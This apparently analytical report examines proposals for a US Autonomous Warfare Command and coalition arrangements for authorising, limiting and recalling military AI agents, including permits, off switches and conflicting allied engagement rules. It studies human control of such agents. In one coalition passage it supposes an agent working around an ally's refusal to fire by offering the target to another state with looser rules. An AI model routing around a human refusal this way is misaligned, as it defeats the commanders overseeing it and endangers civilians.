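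Combat is a demanding test, but some results take much longer to establish than others. A commander knows within minutes whether a drone hit something. It can take months to establish that the target was a school, and by then the Pentagon may have ordered thousands more of the same drone. If the Pentagon buys more of whatever succeeds in combat, someone needs to count the mistakes before the next order.

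The services have acted without waiting for the command. On 1 October the Acting Secretary of the Army, Adam Telle, ordered the creation of an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and a single executive post for buying autonomous systems, according to a legal note in the National Law Review.

On 30 November West and Strasiser sent a one-page memo to senior Pentagon leaders and combatant commanders. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists its main dates:

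| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the force and direct the services on career fields for robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on buying powers and "service-like" authorities |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can start work |

The memo also has a fallback. If Congress passes no legislation, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

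### The Senate's rival command

Senators had proposed their own version before Hegseth's speech. On 11 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its defence bill by 18 votes to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. Under Section 917 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the President "may" establish a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. The command would train forces, develop doctrine, set common standards and write requirements. It would not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, space systems or nuclear command and control.

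The Senate's proposed robotics command would set up a smaller command within each region. These smaller commands would take operational orders from the regional commander but get their money and other resources from the robotics command. Nothing in Hegseth's published plans would answer to two commands in this way. The robotics command could control operations in another command's region only if the commander there handed over control or the Secretary ordered it. For example, a regional headquarters in Hawaii could decide where the drones fly, while the robotics command decided which drones the headquarters had and how crews trained on them.

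Its buying power would be modest. The Secretary could let it buy limited quantities for experiments and first use, with no contract above $20 million. It could also order systems that the services had already listed in a catalogue at agreed prices. By comparison, The Daily Beast, citing Defense One, reports that the Pentagon asked Congress for $54 billion this year for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which Hegseth said would help launch AutoWarCom.

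The bill would also make the robotics commander the main authority on operational testing of robotic systems, except for programmes that the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees. The same officer would write the requirement for a drone, buy the first batch, train its crews and decide whether it works. This would repeat the Atomic Energy Commission's problem, although the officer would at least answer for the drone's performance.

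Neither plan has secure support. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in early December that backing for AutoWarCom in the annual defence bill looked weak. The National Law Review notes that only the Senate's version of the bill contains section 917. Funding is also uncertain because the Pentagon put the $54 billion request in a separate budget bill (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*). On 5 December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, accepted that that bill would probably not pass, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*.

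### Whether the command needs a new law

Vincent writes that creating a new unified combatant command requires a statute. According to the National Law Review note, however, the President can create the command under existing law but may need legislation for its special powers over buying and budgets.

The law supports the second view. Section 161, in govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, requires the President to establish combatant commands through the Secretary of Defense, with the Chairman's advice. Outside wartime, the President must notify and brief Congress within 60 days of creating one, but does not have to wait for its approval. President Trump ordered the creation of Space Command with a short memo in December 2018. The Senate would still have to confirm a four-star commander, so it could leave the command without a permanent head.

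Congress matters more for the "service-like" powers. Special Operations Command has authority to buy because Congress wrote it into section 167. Joint Forces Command, which ran military experiments, is a less encouraging precedent. Congress gave it some authority to buy equipment in 2003, in section 167a, but President Obama approved the command's abolition in a 2011 memo, and Congress repealed the section in 2018. The Senate bill would put the robotics command in a new section 167a.

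If Congress does nothing, Hegseth could still delegate some of his own powers to the new command, as the November memo anticipates, but he can't delegate powers he doesn't have or spend money that Congress hasn't provided. Another secretary could take the powers back with a signature, and another president could abolish the command. That may not matter much for a body that buys drones, but it would matter a great deal for one that has to refuse commanders' requests, because commanders could wait for a new secretary or press the present one to withdraw its powers.

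### A home for limits, or for buying and fielding

In the November memo, West and Strasiser announced AutoWarCom's approved mission, which is to bring together the force and industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win the "cost exchange", meaning to make a war more expensive for the enemy than for the United States. The published wording does not mention who may let a machine act without approval, who can withdraw that permission, or who keeps the records.

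As described so far, the command's job is buying and fielding. It may later acquire a role in operations, because its mission also includes the word "operationalize" and a four-star combatant commander would normally direct forces. In The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth's Big Project*, Mark Cancian, a senior adviser at CSIS, calls it "a very bad idea" for a distant, separate command to take over drone operations, which have to be closely coordinated with those of the units around them.

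The Pentagon still has some power over limits through buying and fielding. The portfolio office could refuse to certify any armed drone that lacks an enforcement layer, a tested off switch and a log that its users can't edit. It could also require every drone to accept signed permits in the same format, so that a regional commander could tighten the limits on all of them at once. These standards would be useful, and no other office is as well placed to impose them.

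However, they would leave the most important choices open. A certificate can show that a drone stays within its permit, but somebody has to decide what the permit allows in the Taiwan Strait on a particular night. Many agents are also outside the portfolio. The planning agents in Agent Network don't drive vehicles, and the Senate's command would exclude autonomous cyber capabilities, even though cyber agents may act faster than any drone.

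### Other proposals for a home

Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* would have the Joint Staff's directorate for doctrine and training, known as J-7, work with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to define how much authority machines may have for each function, level of command and degree of risk. Machines might advise on some tasks, make recommendations on others and "orchestrate" a few. The company wants stricter human judgment for lethal or escalatory actions, which seems right. Scale AI, which sells planning software to the Pentagon, would let machines take on planning sooner.

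Doctrine from the Joint Staff's J-7 would reach every service, so it is a sensible place to define common levels of authority. But the Joint Staff has no executive authority, so J-7 could not make a commander follow them.

The Air & Space Forces Association's *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026) argues against any separate command. The association wants engineers to develop drones together with the crewed aircraft that will fly beside them. The letter quotes David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, who warns that a command built around one technology would separate the machines from "the commanders responsible for the outcome of the fight". The association speaks for the Air Force and Space Force, which would lose influence to a new command, and it has corporate members from the defence industry.

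The warning is fair for a command that runs drones from afar, but less so for section 917, which would leave control of operations with regional commanders. Under the Senate's plan, the two chains of authority could conflict over supply. If a regional commander wanted more reconnaissance drones and the robotics command sent jammers, they would have to take the dispute to the Secretary.

Cancian prefers an agency modelled on the Missile Defense Agency, which develops systems and hands them over to the services. This would keep the agency that buys the systems out of operations, but nobody there would oversee an AI agent's limits after the handover. Experts who spoke to Responsible Statecraft, which favours a more restrained foreign policy, expected a new command to add duplication and waste and to slow the technologies it was meant to promote.

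The Senate bill would also create an Under Secretary of Defense for Cyber, Information, and Networks, who would set the department's policy on adopting AI and supervise the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. The bill would therefore give AI policy to a civilian office and most testing of robots to a general. An agent that hacks an enemy's radar and then sends a drone past it would fall under both.

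| Proposed home | Proposed by | Interest to bear in mind | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Staff directorate | Scale AI | Sells AI agents and planning software | Order a commander to follow its rules |
| The existing services | Air & Space Forces Association | Speaks for two services and has corporate members | Settle limits that affect several services |
| A development agency | Mark Cancian | His think tank accepts money from defence companies | Change an agent's limits after the handover |
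| A robotics command and a new under secretary | Senate committee | Gains more programmes to oversee | Set limits on robots and cyber agents together |

None of these proposals gives one body a say over both an agent's software and its use in operations. That separation might be wise, since Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. But it means that the first people to consider the software and the operation together will be headquarters staff handling an urgent request.

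### One request under three arrangements

Suppose an air wing in the Pacific has an agent that directs 12 jamming drones. A jammer fills a radar's receiver with noise so the radar's crew can't track aircraft. The agent asks an officer for approval before it jams anything, which takes about 90 seconds, but an enemy battery can fire 30 seconds after it switches on its radar. The colonel in command therefore requests permission for the agent to jam any enemy radar of three types without prior approval, within a marked area and for 14 days.

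Jamming can kill people indirectly if it hits the wrong radar, such as one guiding an airliner or protecting a friendly ship. American forces therefore keep a list of restricted frequencies. Some are "taboo" because friendly forces must never lose them, some are "protected" while friendly units use them, and some are "guarded" because intelligence staff are listening to the enemy on them. Jamming may also lead an enemy to conclude that an attack has begun, because its radars have suddenly failed.

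Suppose that in tests the agent mistook 3 per cent of friendly and civilian radars for one of the three types, and that it will come across ten such friendly or civilian radars a day in the marked area. On average, it would jam the wrong radar 0.3 times a day, or about four times in 14 days. In an area with 100 a day, it would do so about 42 times in the same period. The testers know the error rate and the wing's staff know how many radars the agent is likely to come across, so neither group can work out the risk alone.

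Under central control, the request goes to an office in Washington that sets limits for the whole force. The office has the test results, requests the traffic figures from Hawaii and takes nine days. It approves jamming for two of the three types and leaves out the third because it resembles a civilian radar common in Europe. There are no such civilian radars near the colonel, so the colonel's crews lose some protection for no local benefit. The office's director signs the permission, and the office can revoke it for every copy of the agent at once. If the colonel objects, the complaint goes to the combatant commander, who can take it to the Secretary. Until the Secretary decides, the agent keeps asking an officer about the third type.

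Under distributed control, the air commander for the Pacific signs the permission the same afternoon, although nobody on the staff has read the test report. On the third day, the agent jams the radar of an American destroyer for a minute, and the ship's captain spends two hours finding out who did it. Both the air commander and the combatant commander above can revoke the permission. If the Navy and the air commander disagree, the combatant commander can settle it within hours. The testers in Washington may be alarmed by the 3 per cent, but they have no part in the decision, so any objection they have must go up to the Secretary.

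In a dual-homed arrangement, a small office at the Pacific headquarters handles the request. Its director answers to the combatant commander for whether the agents meet operational needs, and to a technical authority in Washington for whether they work as tested. An engineer in the office signs for the 3 per cent error rate and the off switch. The air commander signs for the area, the duration and the four expected mistakes. The enforcement layer accepts the permit only if it has both signatures.

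The two signatories finish in a day because each needs a number the other has. They approve all three types, but bar the agent from every frequency on the restricted list and make the permit expire after 12 hours unless the office renews it.

| | Central | Distributed | Dual-homed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Director of the office in Washington | Air commander | Engineer and air commander |
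| Who can revoke | The office, for every copy | Air commander or combatant commander | Either signatory alone |
| Who ends a deadlock | The Secretary | The combatant commander, or the Secretary if testers object | The two superiors, then the Secretary |
| What applies meanwhile | The agent asks an officer | The agent keeps its new freedom | The agent asks an officer |
| Main danger | A slow answer that fits other places better | Nobody weighs the test results | The signatories block each other |

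The office that answers to two chains of authority has its first real dispute on the fifth day. The supplier has updated the model that recognises radars, so the engineer revokes the permit until testers can measure the new error rate, which will take two days. The air commander has a raid leaving in eight hours and wants the permit restored.

The rule for settling such a dispute has to exist before it starts. The Secretary could order that the agent go back to asking an officer as soon as either signatory revokes the permit, and that both must sign to restore it. If the signatories haven't agreed within two hours, the combatant commander and the technical authority take over. If those two haven't agreed after two more hours, the Secretary or the deputy decides in writing, which leaves the crews four hours to prepare. Restoring the old version of the model in the meantime would make the 3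 per cent figure valid again and might end the dispute without involving anyone senior.

The combatant commander may also need an emergency power, since the Secretary could be asleep or out of contact. One version would let the commander restore the permit once, for 12 hours, with an automatic notice to the Secretary and an entry in the log. If the commander could use this power repeatedly, he or she could keep the permit in force for the rest of the war without the engineer's signature.

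The engineer's signature also means little if the technical authority wants the engineer to approve. The obvious candidate for that authority in the Pentagon of 2026 is the portfolio office, whose head has to get drones to the troops as fast as possible. A separate safety official with a fixed term, whom neither the portfolio head nor the combatant commander could dismiss alone, could better support an engineer who delays a raid.

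## Coalitions and national differences

The Secretary of Defense can settle any dispute over an agent inside the Pentagon, but nobody has that authority across a coalition. A safety official who can delay an American air raid has no say over an Australian frigate in the same task group. Each government lends its forces to a coalition commander for certain tasks and keeps the right to withdraw them or forbid some uses. In Afghanistan, several NATO members used these restrictions, which officers call caveats, to keep their troops out of the most dangerous provinces.

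A government can also back an officer who refuses a coalition order. In June 1999 General Wesley Clark, the American who led NATO's forces in Europe, told Lieutenant General Mike Jackson, the British head of the force in Kosovo, to block the runways at Pristina airport so that Russian reinforcements couldn't land. Jackson replied that he would not start a third world war for Clark, and the British government supported Jackson. Blycha and colleagues point out that each state answers for the conduct of its own forces, so software that connects allied forces has to allow for this kind of refusal.

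### One country's data, another country's weapon

A state that supplies data gets no authority over the weapons that use it, but it can attach conditions to the data or stop supplying it. CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it thought American strikes on them were illegal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the story false.

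The officer who receives an ally's data has a harder problem. An opinion article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, imagines an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to decide on a target that a partner's AI model has recommended with a confidence score of 94 per cent. A partner's intelligence staff have studied the target for 16 hours, but the commander has met none of them. The commander asks the legal officer whether they are operating to the partner's standard or Australia's.

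An Australian commander is legally accountable to Australia, but according to The Cove, Australians deployed with allies in practice work to whatever standard the partner has built into the targeting tool. The article proposes that the legal officer ask five questions, including whether Australia's own rules of engagement allow the strike and where the data came from. But in its scenario the legal officer has only 30 seconds to advise, or six seconds per question. Staff would have to answer most of the questions before the recommendation arrived, for example by finding out which rules the partner's tool applies.

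### Three states and one missile

On Air University's page *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare*, US Air Force headquarters asks researchers how a coalition can quickly combine sensors, decision-makers and weapons from countries with different rules of engagement. It also asks what gives an autonomous system its nationality. Lars Okmark found in a 2025 thesis, which the page summarises, that maritime law gives no clear way to establish the nationality of an uncrewed vessel.

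Suppose three allies escort merchant ships through a strait. One flies a surveillance drone, another runs an AI agent that matches threats to weapons, and the third owns the crewed frigate that carries the only missiles.

| State | Its rule | How it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The drone's owner | Allies may use its data only for attacks at least 5 km from any merchant ship | Cut the feed |
| The agent's owner | The agent may propose a target only if it is at least 90% confident that the target is hostile | Stop the agent from proposing targets |
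| The missile's owner | An officer may fire only at boats within 3 km of a merchant ship | Keep the launcher locked |

Each rule is sensible. The drone's owner worries that a missile might miss a small boat and home in on a tanker. The missile's owner doesn't want to kill fishermen, so it waits until a boat is close enough to be an obvious threat.

A speedboat full of explosives heads for a tanker, and the agent estimates a 95 per cent probability that it is hostile. The drone's owner allows an attack only when the boat is at least 5 km from the tanker, and the missile's owner only when it is at most 3 km away. If the coalition applies the strictest rule to everyone, an attack is not lawful at any distance. The coalition then has to let the boat through, although any of the three states could have defended the tanker under its own rules with its own drone, agent and missile.

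Applying the strictest rule works well when rules differ only in degree. If one ally lets any officer approve an attack and another requires the captain's approval, the captain can approve it for both. It fails when rules guard against different dangers, because together they can be far stricter than any government intended. At 40 knots, the speedboat covers the last 3 km in less than two and a half minutes, too little time for three governments to negotiate. The coalition's staff could instead test everyone's rules against likely attacks before the ships sail, to find cases in which nobody may act. The drone's owner might then agree to an exception for boats that are already attacking.

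All three states can refuse, but with different effects. The drone's owner can cut the feed, and the data it has already sent soon goes out of date because the boat moves more than a kilometre a minute. But the owner cannot take that data back, and it may never learn what its allies used it for.

The agent's owner probably has the most influence, though its responsibility is the least obvious. If the agent leaves the speedboat off the list, the frigate's officer may not know there was a decision to make.

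The state that owns the missile makes the final decision and will get most of the blame for a bad shot. But its officer may see only what the other two states send, much like the Patriot crew in 2003 that could not see the wider air picture. At a minimum, the officer should know how old the data is, whether a person has identified the boat, and whose rules the agent has applied.

The missile's owner could also let the agent fire the missile directly. Oktenli writes in *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (Global Security Review, 2026) that the Australian, British and American navies have already shown in exercises that they can control one another's autonomous systems. With no officer at the launcher to refuse an order, the owner would have to set beforehand which launches to refuse, for instance with a signed permit that other states' agents can narrow but not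 widen.

An agent may also work around an ally's refusal to attack. If one country declines to use its frigate against a boat, an agent assigned to stop boats quickly might offer the target to another ally with looser rules. Human planners already give missions to countries whose national caveats allow them, and this is often harmless. Another ship should take over if the frigate is short of missiles, but if the frigate's officer refused because the boat looks like a fishing vessel, the next ally needs to know that. A coalition could therefore require the reason for a refusal to be passed on with the target.

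Blycha and colleagues propose that each state register its own systems, and that any two systems that work together share a signed agreement listing both states' caveats. The enforcement layers on both sides would have to run the same version of the agreement, which would stop an agent from relying on an outdated version of an ally's caveat. But if the agreement contained the contradiction between the 5 km and 3 km rules, both layers would enforce the contradictory rules and the speedboat would still get through.

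### What an enemy can learn by probing

Oktenli thinks differences like these weaken extended deterrence, a state's promise to defend its allies so that nobody attacks them. If one ally's machines respond to a provocation and another's do not, an enemy can design provocations that trigger only one of them, and learn more about the machines' rules each time. Oktenli also fears that a machine belonging to an ally under American protection will open fire and leave the United States facing an escalation it did not choose. The United States and Japan agreed guidelines on consulting each other in December 2024, but these assume that ministers and commanders have time to talk.

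Human pilots can also draw allies into a crisis. In November 2015 Turkish jets shot down a Russian bomber that, according to Turkey, had been in Turkish airspace for 17 seconds. Turkey's NATO allies held an emergency meeting, declared their solidarity and called for calm, but they did not have to fight. If a machine caused a similar incident, the United States could still decide how far to support its ally, though it might have less time if other machines were already shooting back.

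Oktenli proposes making authority legible, compatible and reversible. Allies would publish standard profiles of what their systems may do alone, what triggers human review and how to recall the systems. They would adopt a common, tested way to halt any coalition system, regardless of which country operates it. They would also agree in advance how to report, review and, if necessary, reverse an engagement by an autonomous system.

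Publishing the profiles conflicts with the usual practice of keeping rules of engagement secret. It is also hard to reconcile with Oktenli's own warning that visibly different rules give an enemy "a map of where the alliance hesitates". A government might reasonably reply that keeping the profiles secret is the best protection.

An enemy can work out a simple rule by testing it, even if the rule is secret. Suppose an ally's patrol drones fire warning shots at any boat that comes within a fixed distance, and the enemy knows only that this distance is between 0 and 16 km. Sending a boat to 8 km shows the enemy which half of the range contains the distance. If it keeps testing the midpoint of the remaining range, it can narrow the distance to within 1 km in four approaches. Human crews would be harder to predict from such tests because they don't react the same way every time.

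States can use different settings in peace and in war, as they already do with some radars, so an enemy can't discover the wartime settings by probing with fishing boats in peacetime. States have good reason to keep these settings secret from enemies, but less reason to keep them from an ally who will be operating in the same strait.

Allies could publish the parts of a profile that help an enemy least, such as who may authorise an attack and that someone can recall the weapon, and share distances and confidence thresholds privately. An ally reluctant to do even that could let its system answer yes or no when a partner's agent asks whether it may engage a particular target. A partner could work out the rule by asking enough hypothetical questions, but the questions would be logged.

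Allies' rules can be compatible without being identical, and differences can make them harder for an enemy to learn. An enemy needs up to 12 approaches to find three allies' warning distances if they are all different, but only four if the allies share one. Allies mainly need to remove contradictions like the one in the strait.

A common halt procedure would let an officer stop an ally's drone that is diving at a hospital, when there may be no time to find its owner. But an enemy who learned the procedure could disarm the whole coalition. One reasonable division of authority would let any ally halt another's attack but leave each state in sole control of its own missile defences. No procedure can reverse the sinking of a ship, so an agreement to "walk back" an engagement is mostly a commitment to tell the other side quickly that it was a mistake.

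### Australia, Britain and China

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for what each AI-enabled function does. The role passes from one official to another as a system moves from purchase into service, and the officials must document each transfer. Accountable Officers may delegate authority down the chain of command but remain accountable. They are also responsible for choosing how people will control the system, including whether a human is in the loop or on the loop.

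This covers more than Directive 3000.09 because it applies to a logistics tool as well as a missile. But the examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who provide equipment and do not usually lead operations. The commander who uses the system is accountable for their own part in the result. Australia has therefore made someone accountable for the tool, but how far the commander may rely on it at 02:47 depends on doctrine, which The Cove reports is still under review.

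The settings don't mention allies' systems, but they apply to AI that Australian forces use, which presumably includes a partner's targeting model. It is unclear who the model's Accountable Officer would be. That official would have to document and accept the model's limitations, which would be difficult if the partner didn't let Australia examine it.

Britain's position on AI and target selection leaves more to context. Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this by supervising the weapon as it operates or by setting its limits beforehand, so the policy allows something close to standing delegation. According to The Cove, a November 2024 version of the Ministry of Defence's later directive on AI asks for "appropriate human oversight". The ministry has also appointed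 responsible AI officers in its component organisations. An ally can't tell from this wording whether a British frigate would wait for an officer's approval before firing, because that depends on the weapon, the mission and rules of engagement that Britain does not publish.

China's defence law places the armed forces under the Communist Party's leadership. Xi Jinping heads both the Party and its Central Military Commission, which commands the forces. Lower down, a unit's commander shares leadership with a political commissar, and a Party committee makes major decisions collectively. In an emergency, the commander may act first and report to the committee later.

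If an agent acts in seconds, the Party committee has no time to meet, so it would have to exercise its authority by approving the agent's limits in advance. Party control could make Chinese leaders slow to let junior officers use such agents. It could also make agents attractive to leaders who trust software more than officers to follow instructions. There isn't enough evidence to choose between these possibilities, because China publishes little of its operational doctrine and outsiders can't easily tell which commanders may let a machine act alone.

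China has been more open about which weapons it considers unacceptable. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it listed five features of such weapons: they are lethal, operate without human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and expand their own abilities by learning. The paper seems to mean that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five, in which case a working off switch is enough to make it acceptable. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement settles which humans in China would have authority over an agent.

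### The 2023 declaration and the UN talks

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Dozens of states have endorsed it, including Australia and Britain but not China, though it is not legally binding. Its measures include compliance with international law and adequate training, according to EX2's *Australia joins declaration on safe and responsible AI*. Endorsers also commit to reviewing the legality of weapons, testing systems throughout their lives, and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

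The declaration assigns authority only in general terms. Under it, senior officials should oversee the uses of AI with the most serious consequences, and forces should use AI within a responsible human chain of command. Each government decides which officials these are. In the strait, all three states could follow the declaration and still disagree about whether anyone may fire.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons have left the same question open. A group of government experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the chair's summary in a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report requires "control and human judgment" in the use of these weapons and includes measures on responsibility. An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), asked states to operate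 the weapons under "a responsible chain of command and control". In March, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed the principle that states cannot transfer responsibility to machines and insisted that chains of command must always be human.

Governments understand human control differently. At the experts' last session, Turkey said that the text does not require constant direct human control and that one paragraph allows autonomous functions within limits a person has already authorised, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia argued the following week that states should choose their own methods of control, while Austria warned against many different national approaches. China welcomed the report and asked for further work by consensus.

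In their report, the experts describe autonomous weapons by what they can do, regardless of what their designers intended. Directive 3000.09 also considers how a weapon's owners intend to use it, so two allies could classify the same drone differently even if both accepted the report.

A wider conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules, the Los Angeles Times reports in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Allied navies already share control of autonomous systems in exercises. If they use those systems in a real operation before 2028, they will have to write their own agreement on who may fire, who may refuse and who may recall a weapon.
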